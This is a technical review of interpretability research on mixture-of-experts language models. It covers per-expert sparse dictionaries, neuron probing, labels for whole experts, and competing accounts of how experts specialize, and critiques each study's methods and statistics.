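### Equal banks for unequal experts

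NR-SAE gives every expert 512 features and lets four of them activate, but experts differ greatly in how often they run and how much they do. Some banks therefore probably train on far fewer outputs than the average of 625,000. *MoE-Sieve* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, reports that 28.5 percent of OLMoE's experts receive less than half of an equal share of their layer's tokens. The figure was 11 percent in a DeepSeek model and 5.2 percent in an older Qwen model with four shared experts.

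The shortage depends on the text as well as the model. *PRIME* (2026) classed 24.5 percent of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B as having near-zero usage on the text it used to guide compression. *HELLoRA* (2026) found that the two busiest of Mixtral's eight experts typically handled over half of a layer's token assignments on a dataset of math word problems, compared with a quarter if the load were equal. A corpus like C4 probably has too few examples for experts that specialize in code or in languages other than English. Adding more of the same text would be inefficient, because most of it would go to dictionaries that already have enough. It would be better to sample text that the rarely used experts process.

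One can't leave out the rarely used experts. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V2-Lite on math problems, where some experts ran on over 10 percent of tokens and many on fewer than 2 percent. Removing the least-used quarter of the experts lowered the model's performance on math benchmarks by more than 10 percent. A poor dictionary for a rarely used expert could therefore miss something important. It would barely affect NR-SAE's published scores, though, because they count every use of an expert and so depend mostly on the frequently used ones. Scores for individual experts, sorted by how often they run, would show how serious the problem is.

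Experts probably need different numbers of features too. Zhuo and colleagues divided the features of whole-layer dictionaries among Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts. The ten experts with the most features accounted for up to 30 percent of all cases in which an expert dominated a feature, compared with about 8 percent if every expert had an equal share. Dictionaries of different sizes might make better use of the same total number of features.

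The fixed budget of four active features per expert is also questionable. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the first-ranked expert's average routing weight is about three times the eighth's. At those weights, an error in the first expert would count almost ten times as much in NR-SAE's loss as the same error in the eighth, but both would get four features. One could instead multiply the activations in all eight open banks by their routing weights and keep the 32 largest.

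Results on Gemma 4 26B-A4B itself also suggest that a few experts matter most. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced which neurons influenced the model's predictions on 23 short prompts and summed the influence of each expert's neurons. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when all experts have equal influence and close to one when a single expert has nearly all of it. The index averaged 0.92 within a layer, compared with 0.62 when they spread the influence evenly over the eight active experts. One or two experts had most of the routed influence in a typical layer.

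In most layers, however, the routed experts together had less influence than the shared expert, which NR-SAE leaves out. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that their tracing method might be responsible for this. If it isn't, even a perfect NR-SAE would miss more than half of the experts' influence in those layers. The simplest remedy would be a separate bank for the shared expert. It would have plenty of data because it would run on every token, and it could be larger to match that expert's 2,112 neurons.

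### Duplicate features and missing tests

When several experts write the same concept, each expert's dictionary has to learn it separately. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) found duplicate features in dictionaries that learn their own router. Bistras and Johnson have not checked whether NR-SAE has them too.

There is reason to expect some overlap between the experts' dictionaries. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the neurons most closely tied to particular subjects in several MoE models. By one measure of spread, a subject's neurons typically occupied the equivalent of 14 to 38 percent of the experts, depending on the model, which would be 18 to 49 experts in a layer of 128. Neurons for one subject don't all represent the same concept, but with neurons spread this widely, more than one expert could easily represent the same concept.

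Close routing decisions could add more duplicates. According to *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), the eight selected experts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B receive only about 30 percent of the router's total probability. Some unselected experts may score nearly as high as the selected ones. Two similar tokens could then use different banks, and someone studying a concept would see one feature switch off and a seemingly unrelated one switch on. Comparing decoder directions across banks would catch many of these duplicates, though two experts with different subspaces might write the same concept in different directions.

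Nobody has yet examined what NR-SAE's features respond to, so a higher score may not mean more readable features. Bistras and Johnson also haven't changed any features to see how that affects the model's behavior, or measured how well the model predicts text with the reconstructions in place of the real outputs. The component score is a poor guide to how well the model would predict text, because errors in the eight outputs might cancel or reinforce each other when the layer adds them up. Gemma 4 also normalizes the outputs of its sublayers, as Google DeepMind explains, so an error in one expert's output can change the scale of the layer's whole output.

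It is also unclear whether the model's own router is the best way to select a dictionary's features, or just a convenient one because it needs no training. Bistras and Johnson suggest comparing it with a new router trained to choose among the same 128 banks, but they have not done this.

There appear to be no published results for dictionaries trained on individual experts of Mixtral, OLMoE or Qwen. The GitHub repository *moe-sae* (joelburget, 2024) contains scripts for training SAEs on Mixtral and OLMoE, but its description includes no results and doesn't specify whether each SAE is for a single expert. The published evidence for expert-aligned dictionaries therefore comes from one layer of one model. Repeating the experiment on other layers or models should be fairly easy, because Bistras and Johnson have released their code and a run takes only ten million tokens.

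The most obvious missing baseline uses the expert's own neurons. For each selected expert, it would add up the contributions of the four neurons that contribute most to the expert's output, with no training. As Bistras and Johnson note, the comparison would be uneven. The baseline could choose from 704 neurons, while a bank has 512 features, and it could use negative values. It would also have to run the expert to get the neurons' values, while the transcoder version needs only the layer's input. But if four neurons reproduced an expert's output as well as four trained features, there would be much less reason to train an SAE for each expert.

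## The case for reading neurons and experts without a trained dictionary

An MoE layer partly resembles a sparse dictionary, because its router activates only a small part of a very wide layer on each token and sends each expert only some of the tokens. If this keeps unrelated concepts apart, researchers may be able to interpret an expert's neurons, or the expert as a whole, without training a dictionary. They would then avoid the training compute, the reconstruction error, and features that change from one training run to the next.

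Some support for this comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data with known concepts. In dense toy models, whether a concept ends up in superposition depends on how rare and how important it is, and a small change in either can have an abrupt effect. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found no such abrupt changes in toy MoE models. The share of experts that are active was a better guide than rarity or importance, and models with a smaller share were more monosemantic. Experts also came to represent coherent combinations of concepts, but this depended on starting training from suitable weights.

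If real models behave like the toy ones, the trend toward many small experts with few active at a time makes models easier to interpret and reduces the compute needed to run them.

### Looking for one neuron per concept

Herbst and colleagues tested this on real models with k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept such as "this token is in a code comment".

1. Record the neurons' values on some tokens with the concept and some without it.
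2. For each neuron i, calculate how far apart its average values on the two sets are: a_i = |mean of h_i with the concept − mean of h_i without it|.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences and train a simple classifier on those alone.
4. Measure the classifier's F1 score on held-out tokens.

If one neuron works almost as well as 64, it comes close to representing the concept by itself. If the score keeps rising as more neurons are added, the concept is spread over many neurons.

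The researchers probed six dense and six MoE models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 20 elements of code, 12 parts of LaTeX documents and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token starts with a capital letter. In all four categories, the MoE models did better than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters. Their lead was largest at k = 1, where they often had near-perfect scores.

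MoE models have more parameters in total, which could explain the lead. To check, the researchers compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of them on each token. OLMoE still did much better.

Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored higher than comparable dense models but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6 percent. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing itself makes neurons more monosemantic.

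### How the probing test favors MoE models

For each concept and each k, the researchers trained a probe on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of an MoE model, then reported the best result. This gives an MoE model far more chances to do well.

| Model | Probes to choose from | Neurons in the whole model | Test tokens per probe | Best score if every probe is really 80% accurate |
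|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 352,256 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 3,670,016 | 313 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 4,718,592 | 78 | 95% |

The last column roughly estimates the score that luck alone could produce. Each concept has 5,000 tokens, a quarter of them held out for testing. An expert's probe uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, so with balanced routing a Qwen3 expert would have about 78 test tokens. Scores based on so few tokens are noisy, and the best of 6,144 will be much too high. The estimate assumes that the researchers picked the best probe by its test score, which seems likely because they describe no separate data for choosing it.

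Luck would therefore produce the same ranking that Herbst and colleagues attribute to sparser routing. It would also raise scores most at k = 1, where they have the most room to rise. The real effect could be smaller than in the table, because an expert that specializes in a concept will receive more of that concept's tokens. Testing each winning probe on new tokens would remove the problem.

Using only routed tokens causes a second problem. The 5,000 tokens are half positive and half negative, but the router can upset this balance, and the researchers don't mention restoring it. If a share p of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that always answers yes gets an F1 score of

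2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.67 when p is one half and 0.95 when p is 0.9. An expert that handles mostly nouns could then produce a noun probe that scores well even if none of its neurons distinguished nouns from other tokens. This effect could be larger when the router is more selective.

The filter also hides how much of a concept a neuron misses. Suppose the router sends 30 percent of comment tokens to one expert, which has a neuron that detects them perfectly. The F1 score is 1 on that expert's tokens but only 0.46 on the text as a whole, because the neuron isn't computed for the other 70 percent of comment tokens. The filter is reasonable for studying what a neuron does when its expert runs, but finding every comment would require neurons from several experts.

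The comparison within the OLMo family doesn't settle the question either. OLMoE has about three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, so each concept may be more likely to get its own neuron, with or without a router. Comparing Mixtral with Qwen3 is more informative because their neuron counts differ by less than a third. But the two models come from different developers, and the researchers ran Mixtral, but not Qwen3, at reduced (8-bit) precision. The best evidence would come from models that have the same training data and number of neurons and differ only in how many experts are active.

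### A stricter test with word pairs

A probe shows that a neuron can help detect a chosen concept, but not that the neuron responds only to that concept. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's word-pair test on the dense Gemma 3 4B, probes on neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, which is close to perfect, yet the text that most activated the best neuron for a pair never contained that pair.

Neurons in the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B passed this second check for 20.1 percent of the pairs, compared with 0.6 percent for neurons in the dense Qwen3-4B. A separate set of Gemma 4 neurons, apparently those of the shared expert, passed for 0.9 percent.

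This is better evidence for readable neurons than the probing scores, because a neuron picked by luck would be very unlikely to have the right word pair in its top example. It is less clear that routing explains the result. The test covered the first six layers, where Gemma 4 has about 540,000 routed neurons and Gemma 3 4B has about 61,000. A model with nine times as many neurons has more room for neurons specific to individual word pairs. The reason may not matter to someone who only wants to read the neurons. But four fifths of the pairs had no such neuron, and the best transcoder for Gemma 3 4B did far better.

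### Labeling a whole expert

Herbst and colleagues also propose to interpret each expert as a single unit. If its neurons are fairly monosemantic and the router gives it related tokens, they argue, its output as a whole should have a describable purpose. An expert can be selected and still contribute almost nothing, so they measured its activity on a token by the length of what it adds to the residual stream:

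g_j ‖E_j(x)‖

They ran the models on 2 million tokens of varied text, in sequences of 32 tokens, and for each expert kept the 40 sequences with the highest peak. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read 20 of these, along with the tokens that the expert's output most promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label. Gemini then received the label with ten of the remaining sequences and ten from other experts in the layer, and judged which sequences matched the label.

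The researchers labeled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, an MoE model from Baidu. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for answering yes every time, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

Some of the failures came from bad labels rather than from incoherent experts. One OLMoE expert responds to ordinary verbs after words like "can" and "to". Gemini labeled it an expert for verbs of achievement, based on examples that included "defeat" and "prevail". The judge rejected nine of the ten correct examples because they contained verbs like "pull" and "call".

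The high scores show only how well a label fits an expert's strongest activations, because both the label and the test come from its 40 strongest sequences. With balanced routing, a Qwen3 expert would process about 125,000 of the 2 million tokens, so the 40 peaks make up about 0.03 percent of the tokens it processes. An expert could have one clear role at its peaks and several others the rest of the time.

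### Does the label predict what the expert does?

To test whether labeled experts influence the model's output, the researchers used Gemini to write 20 new prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, based on the experts' labels. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target word's score.

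In most cases, the labeled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router skipped it 80 percent of the time.

The top eight is an easy standard, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing. Any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will reach it. The control result is also close to chance, since a balanced router would leave out any given expert 87.5 percent of the time. The experiment does show that the labels predict routing on new text, which is useful. But Herbst and colleagues describe it as capturing causal mechanics, although they didn't remove or change any experts. Their measure also leaves out an expert's effects through later layers.

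### Narrow tasks or broad subjects

The researchers conclude from the labels that experts perform narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE's last layer is active inside LaTeX formatting and promotes closing brackets. On this view, its task is to close brackets, and LaTeX is the context in which it does so. Another expert completes the terminology of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 handles the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

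They supported this with a measurement that doesn't depend on labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, varying the number from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. For each expert, they measured how much the clusters it promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with narrow clusters than with broad ones. They take this as evidence against the experts being broad specialists.

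This result is partly mathematical, because merging narrow clusters into broader ones can shrink the measured difference or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. The 5,000 clusters weren't exact subdivisions of the 10, but the same tendency should apply, so even a biology expert would probably score higher with narrow clusters. The low scores with 10 clusters are more relevant evidence, because a broad specialist should score high there.

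Narrow promotion also doesn't mean an expert has only one task. Lasy and colleagues argue that experts specialize in several unrelated narrow features at once, which would be consistent with the same measurement. Herbst and colleagues accept that some superposition probably remains, and that concepts may be in superposition across experts. If so, a label for one expert would describe only part of the computation.

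### Tracing a prediction through neurons

An expert's label summarizes its behavior across many texts, but explaining one prediction requires knowing which neurons mattered on that prompt. In the Gemma 4 26B-A4B circuits that Shabalin and Piotrowski traced, one or two routed experts usually accounted for most of the routed influence in a layer.

The method discards neurons with little influence, and when only a few neurons remain in a layer, influence will look concentrated in a few experts regardless of how the model distributes it. But influence was still concentrated in layers where every circuit kept at least 20 routed neurons. The Gini index in those layers was 0.88, close to the 0.92 for all layers, while an even spread over the eight active experts would have given 0.55. This concentration makes reading neurons less work, because one would usually have to examine only one or two experts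 per layer instead of all eight.

The researchers also examined a few circuits by hand in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 512 experts per layer. Many layers had one dominant expert whose influential neurons responded to similar themes. The researchers suspect that a model may represent a concept with a few neurons from the same expert. If so, readers would need to interpret neurons in small groups, and a list of individual descriptions doesn't show which neurons belong together.

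The shared expert in Gemma 4 is a bigger difficulty. It had more than half of the total influence in most layers. It also runs on every token, so the argument that routing reduces superposition doesn't apply to it, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe its neurons as largely polysemantic. Unless the tracing method overstates the shared expert's role, the most influential neurons in Gemma 4 may be among the hardest to read. OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B avoid this problem because they have no shared expert.

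### Keeping only the strongest neurons

A transcoder explains a layer with a few dozen active features. One could instead keep the few dozen neurons with the largest values and set the rest to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this in dense models, typically with 32 to 128 neurons per token. On its own, this worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, it produced a larger error than replacing the layer's output with its average.

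A small correction made a large difference. If y is the output of the remaining neurons, the corrected output is

ŷ = W y + b

where W is a trained matrix that starts as the identity. Each neuron still contributes one fixed direction, but W can change that direction. For Gemma 3 4B, W has 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,144 features.

With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. But the corrected neurons reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders did. This pattern held across several dense models and suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on predictions.

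However, the comparison is biased toward the neurons, because the researchers trained W partly to minimize KL divergence, while standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct the layer's output. Giving each transcoder a correction matrix with the same training would be a fairer test. On another measure, the transcoders did better. At practical sizes, circuits built from the best Gemma transcoders accounted for more of the model's computation than neuron circuits of the same size.

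Other results from dense models are encouraging for neurons. In all eight models tested, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature on average across 113 classification tasks. A language model could also distinguish neurons by their strongest activations about as well as it could distinguish transcoder features. It did worse when the examples included weaker activations, so a neuron's description may be reliable only when the neuron is strongly active.

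Editing neurons' outputs can also change a model's behavior. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found 41 neurons linked to distress, which the model expressed when users repeatedly rejected its answers to impossible puzzles. Reversing and amplifying these neurons' outputs reduced the share of conversations with a high distress rating from 66 to 31 percent, without changing scores on two standard benchmarks.

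Nobody appears to have tested pruned neurons as a replacement for an MoE layer, but the method would carry over easily. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer in which each neuron's value is multiplied by its expert's routing weight. One could keep only the active neurons with the largest products. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 64 neurons would be about 1 percent of the 6,144 that run on each token. The original router would stay in place, so the replacement's output could jump wherever the real layer's does. A transcoder has to learn these jumps from examples.

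### Models designed to be readable

If sparse activity makes neurons easier to read, developers could also design models with sparser activity. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X uses ReLU inside each expert, so most neurons output exactly zero. Its router estimates which experts will have the fewest active neurons and selects those.

The researchers first trained models on chess games, where the board position provides a known set of concepts. They measured how well they could reconstruct the board from a layer's neurons. MoE-X scored 0.840, compared with 0.734 for an ordinary MoE and 0.608 for a dense model. Nearly all of the gain over the ordinary MoE came from ReLU, since the score was already 0.829 with ReLU and a standard router.

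On ordinary text, a language model could interpret the neurons of the small MoE-X about as well as the features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, an early dense model. It could interpret the neurons of a larger MoE-X better than the SAE's features, but the SAE was trained on a smaller model. MoE-X also avoids the SAE's reconstruction error, which raised GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 22.8 to 31.6 on one dataset. The small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for an ordinary MoE model.

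Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, tried to make the layer's output readable instead of its neurons. Each layer has 768 experts and activates 38 on each token. Each expert reads the whole input but writes only to its own coordinate of the output, which has 768. The researchers had a language model describe each coordinate from some passages and test the description on others. They then corrected the resulting score for descriptions vague enough to fit other coordinates. The table compares the corrected score for the output coordinates, the same outputs after a random rotation, and SAE features trained on the same outputs.

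| Architecture | Output coordinates | After random rotation | SAE features | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.489 | 2.452 |
| Standard MoE | 0.268 | 0.289 | not tested | 2.220 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.523 | 0.384 | 0.556 | 2.417 |

The new design's coordinates were about as readable as the features of an SAE trained on the dense model, and training an SAE on the new design improved readability only slightly. In the standard MoE model, the coordinates were no more readable than random directions. This is consistent with the findings about neurons, because each output coordinate of a standard MoE layer mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. But the result means that sparse routing alone doesn't make a layer's output readable.

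The standard MoE model was less readable but predicted text much better. It used only 3.3 percent more computation per token, though it also had a third more parameters. Mankash and colleagues didn't train an SAE on it, so they can't say whether a dictionary would make it as readable as their design.

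## Do features follow expert boundaries?

Labeling whole experts makes most sense if each expert handles related concepts. Researchers have given three accounts of the features associated with one expert. The features may share a single topic, such as Java programming. They may serve one narrow task that comes up in many topics, such as closing brackets. Or they may belong to several unrelated topics, such as injuries and electronic components.

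A feature can be associated with an expert because its presence in the residual stream makes the router more likely to select that expert, or because the expert writes it into the layer's output. Lasy and colleagues studied the first kind of association and concluded that experts serve collections of unrelated topics, whereas Zhuo and colleagues studied the second and concluded that experts specialize in coherent subfields.

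### Two hypotheses about specialization

Lasy and colleagues use the term micro-domain for a fine-grained subject, such as anatomy or medical procedures. They argue that some experts must handle several micro-domains, because text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts.

Under the *domain specialization hypothesis*, similar micro-domains share an expert. For example, one expert might handle all medical topics, so a single concept would describe that expert. Under the *superposed specialization hypothesis*, the micro-domains that share an expert are mostly unrelated, so an accurate description of the expert has to list them. The two hypotheses would make the same prediction if a layer had as many experts as there are micro-domains, because each expert could then handle just one.

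The researchers give two reasons to expect unrelated micro-domains to share an expert. One is that concepts that share neurons interfere little with each other if they seldom occur together. Anatomy and disease often occur together, so an expert that handled both would have trouble keeping them apart. Anatomy and the names of spices could share an expert with little interference.

The other reason is that load balancing over small batches can spread each subject over many experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a mathematical version of this idea. Suppose each input in a batch is

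h_i = μ + ξ_i

where μ is the part that all the inputs share and ξ_i is the part that differs. To balance the load, the router has to give every expert nearly the same score for μ, so μ no longer affects which experts it selects. In a batch about one subject, μ would include the subject itself, and the router would learn to ignore it.

The proof uses a simplified balancing loss and assumes small router scores, and Wang and colleagues did not test the idea by training models on small batches. The idea fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that clear specialization by subject appeared only with balancing over the whole batch. It also fits gpt-oss-20b, where the router suppresses the direction that the tokens of a text share in deeper layers. Two models trained without a balancing loss did not show this suppression.

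A linear router can easily group unrelated topics. If the router's input is roughly a sum of feature directions d_f with activations z_f, the score of expert j is

w_j · x ≈ Σ z_f (w_j · d_f)

where w_j is the expert's row of the router matrix. Any strongly active feature that aligns well with w_j can raise this score, and the features that do so need not be related. Wang and colleagues found a matching pattern in five models. Tokens with similar inputs received similar router scores, but some tokens with very different inputs did too. Closely related tokens therefore tend to go to the same experts, and each expert can still serve several unrelated groups of them.

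### Predicting the router's choices

The formula also suggests that residual-stream features should predict routing well. Lasy and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier for each expert to predict whether the router would select that expert, based on a token's active SAE features. They used about a million tokens from layer 11 of OLMoE-1B-7B and layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b.

They compared this with two lookup methods, which predict the experts that most often accompany a given token or token pair. They also trained classifiers on the largest coordinates of the residual stream, either in its original basis or after rotation to its principal components. These classifiers could use only as many coordinates per token as the SAE had active features. The table gives the F1 score averaged over experts.

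| Prediction based on | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest coordinates | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The features did much better than the lookups, especially on gpt-oss-20b. Their lead over the other classifiers is harder to interpret, because the SAE for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features and the residual stream has only 2,880 coordinates. At layer 16, where the SAE reconstructs the stream worst, the features scored only 0.439 and the largest coordinates scored 0.559. A classifier given the whole stream would show how much routing information the SAE loses. Even that classifier would not be perfect, because the SAE reads the stream before the layer's attention sublayer and the router reads it afterwards.

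At layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the prediction score rose from 0.280 with one active feature per token to 0.789 with all 128. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that routing depends on several distinct concepts. But a token in a Java program may have dozens of active features that all concern Java, so the result doesn't show that the features are unrelated.

### Counting the topics behind one expert

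To measure how related the features are, the researchers counted topics as follows.

1. For each expert and token, they calculated a margin: the expert's router score minus the score it has to beat for the router to select it.
2. They estimated how much each active feature adds to the margin. They averaged the positive contributions over tokens where the router selects the expert, and subtracted the same average over all other tokens.
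3. They assigned each feature to at most one expert, preferring the expert with the highest result, and kept the top 20 features for each expert.
4. A language model described each feature. They sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted the clusters that contained any of an expert's 20 features.

An expert with a single topic should occupy one cluster, and an expert with only unrelated features should occupy nearly 20. The averages were 10.8 clusters at layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. If each feature fell into one of 50 equally large clusters at random, the expected number would be

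50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but cover many separate topics. The averages are far from one, which supports this conclusion, but they are also evidence against the interference argument. If the router benefited from grouping dissimilar topics, an expert's features should be at least as scattered as random ones, but they were less scattered.

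The random baseline is probably too high, because real clusters differ in size. If five of the 50 clusters contained half of all the features, the expected number would be 13.4. Shuffling the features among experts would give a better baseline, and the measured averages might be closer to chance than they look.

It is also unrealistic to expect one cluster per expert, even if the domain specialization hypothesis is true. The router in gpt-oss-20b selects four of 32 experts for every token. If there were 50 topics, and each always used a fixed set of four experts, the average expert would serve 50 × 4 / 32 = 6.25 topics. The figure for OLMoE is the same. An expert's topics could still be similar to each other, since a broad domain like computing would probably cover several clusters.

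The count also doesn't show how an expert's features are distributed. Suppose 44 percent of an expert's features are in one topic cluster and the rest are spread evenly over the others. A sample of 20 features would occupy about 11 clusters on average. A sample from an expert with 11 equally important roles would also occupy 11 clusters if it included every role. The share of features in each expert's largest cluster would distinguish these cases.

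Some steps in the method may exaggerate the variety. Inaccurate descriptions can put related features into different clusters. Assigning each feature to only one expert may also leave related features out of an expert's set if other experts respond to them more strongly.

The researchers also ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, such as GitHub and arXiv, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they divided each source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. Some experts had a high ratio for one source, but most ratios were close to one. This is good evidence against the idea that each expert handles one kind of document. It is only weak evidence against narrower specialties, because an expert for geometry, for example, would receive tokens from textbooks, papers and code.

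### Descriptions that list several roles

Lasy and colleagues used these results to develop RouterInterp, which describes an expert using the 45 features that best predict its selection. For each feature, RouterInterp gives a language model passages where the feature is active, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it doesn't. The model then writes one description that merges similar patterns and lists the rest separately.

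The researchers picked expert 2 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b at random. Its description has four parts: injuries and medical conditions, technical and structured writing, the ends of brand names and technical terms, and electronic components. Injuries and electronic components have no obvious connection, so this looks like superposed specialization. But "technical and structured writing" covers code, mathematics, science, law and medicine, which is too broad to explain much.

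To score each description, a second language model used it to predict which passages contained tokens that the router sent to the expert. Each expert had 100 passages, 15 of which contained such tokens. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Basis of the prediction | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp description | 0.602 | 0.492 |
| Description from passages where the expert is active | not reported | 0.417 |
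| Description from frequent token pairs | not reported | 0.417 |
| Whole-expert label, using the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.342 | 0.299 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp did best at every layer tested. The scoring model seems reliable enough for this comparison because, on 150 examples, it agreed with human raters 86 percent of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

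The scores are still low. On gpt-oss-20b, only 47 percent of the passages that the scoring model accepted involved the expert. Even if an expert has only one broad topic, a long list of roles has an advantage over a one-sentence label because it can describe the topic in more detail. Going from 25 to 45 features made descriptions about 90 tokens longer and raised the score by about 0.03.

### Why similar labels score 0.8 in one test and 0.3 in another

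Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most of their whole-expert labels. Lasy and colleagues used the same labeling method and got average F1 scores of 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b. Part of the gap arises because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert on ten positive and ten negative examples, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative. With a larger share of negatives, the same error rates produce a lower F1.

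F1 depends on this balance. Let p be the share of positive examples, r the recall (the share of positives that the scoring model accepts) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of negatives that it accepts). Then

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

When positives are rare, the factor 1 − p is large, so false alarms lower the score more. A model that accepts every example has r = f = 1, which gives 0.67 when half the examples are positive and 0.26 when 15 percent are. Useful labels also score lower when positives are rare. Each label in this table scores 0.8 on a balanced test.

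| Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 with 50% positives | F1 with 15% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The first row is the worst case, so the change in balance alone can't lower a label from 0.8 to below 0.41. The averages of 0.305 and 0.383 must have other causes as well.

One likely cause is the choice of positive examples. Herbst and colleagues used only each expert's 40 strongest sequences, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage with a token that the router sent to the expert, even if the expert contributed almost nothing. This later test is harder, and the labels were not designed for it, since they describe what an expert does at its strongest and need not predict every token it receives.

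The scoring rules also differed. The later scoring model had instructions to reject passages that shared only a word or broad subject with the description. The labels for 19 percent of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

The balance can change which method ranks first. Lasy and colleagues report the average precision (the share of accepted passages that are positive) and recall for three methods on gpt-oss-20b. The last two columns below are rough estimates from these figures, because they are calculated as if the averages came from a single expert.

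| Description based on | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 with 50% positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent token pairs | 0.39 | 0.59 | 16% | 0.67 |
| Passages where the expert is active | 0.30 | 0.81 | 33% | 0.76 |
| RouterInterp features | 0.47 | 0.64 | 13% | 0.72 |

On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the vaguer descriptions based on whole passages would narrowly beat RouterInterp on F1. Recall minus the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the mix of examples, and on this measure RouterInterp scores 51 points to their 48. RouterInterp appears to be better than showing passages to a language model, but by less than the reported F1 scores suggest.

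The scoring dispute also doesn't settle how experts specialize, because a single-topic expert can be labeled badly, and a good label can describe only the strongest of an expert's five topics.

### Coherent subfields in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Zhuo and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with superposed specialization. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, most of the features they sampled from each of four experts matched a single theme. The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

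| | Lasy and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Link between feature and expert | The feature raises the expert's router score | The expert supplies much of the feature's activation |
| Dictionary site | Residual stream before the layer | Summed output of the layer |
| Model | OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Experts per layer | 64 and 32 | 128 |
| Features in the dictionary | 32,768 and 131,072 | 1,048,576 |
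| Features examined per expert | 20 for the cluster test, 45 for descriptions | Up to 2,000 |
| How they chose the features | Largest effect on selection | Random sample of the features the expert dominates |
| What counts as a topic | One of about 50 clusters | A theme chosen for that expert |

An expert with one narrow task could receive inputs from many topics. For example, an expert that closes brackets might respond to separate features for LaTeX, Python and legal citations. The features that predict its selection would then look unrelated, even though its output had one purpose. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group inputs that need similar processing, but they have not tested this. Their suggestion would be consistent with the view of Herbst and colleagues that experts perform narrow tasks.

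The studies' results also differ because they chose features differently. The study that averaged each feature's effect over all of an expert's tokens probably understates how coherent experts are, because averaging favors features that are often active, such as those for punctuation, which fit no particular subject. The study that sampled features at random probably overstates coherence, since a random sample gives rare features as much weight as common ones, and a very wide dictionary may split one concept into many features that all count toward the same theme.

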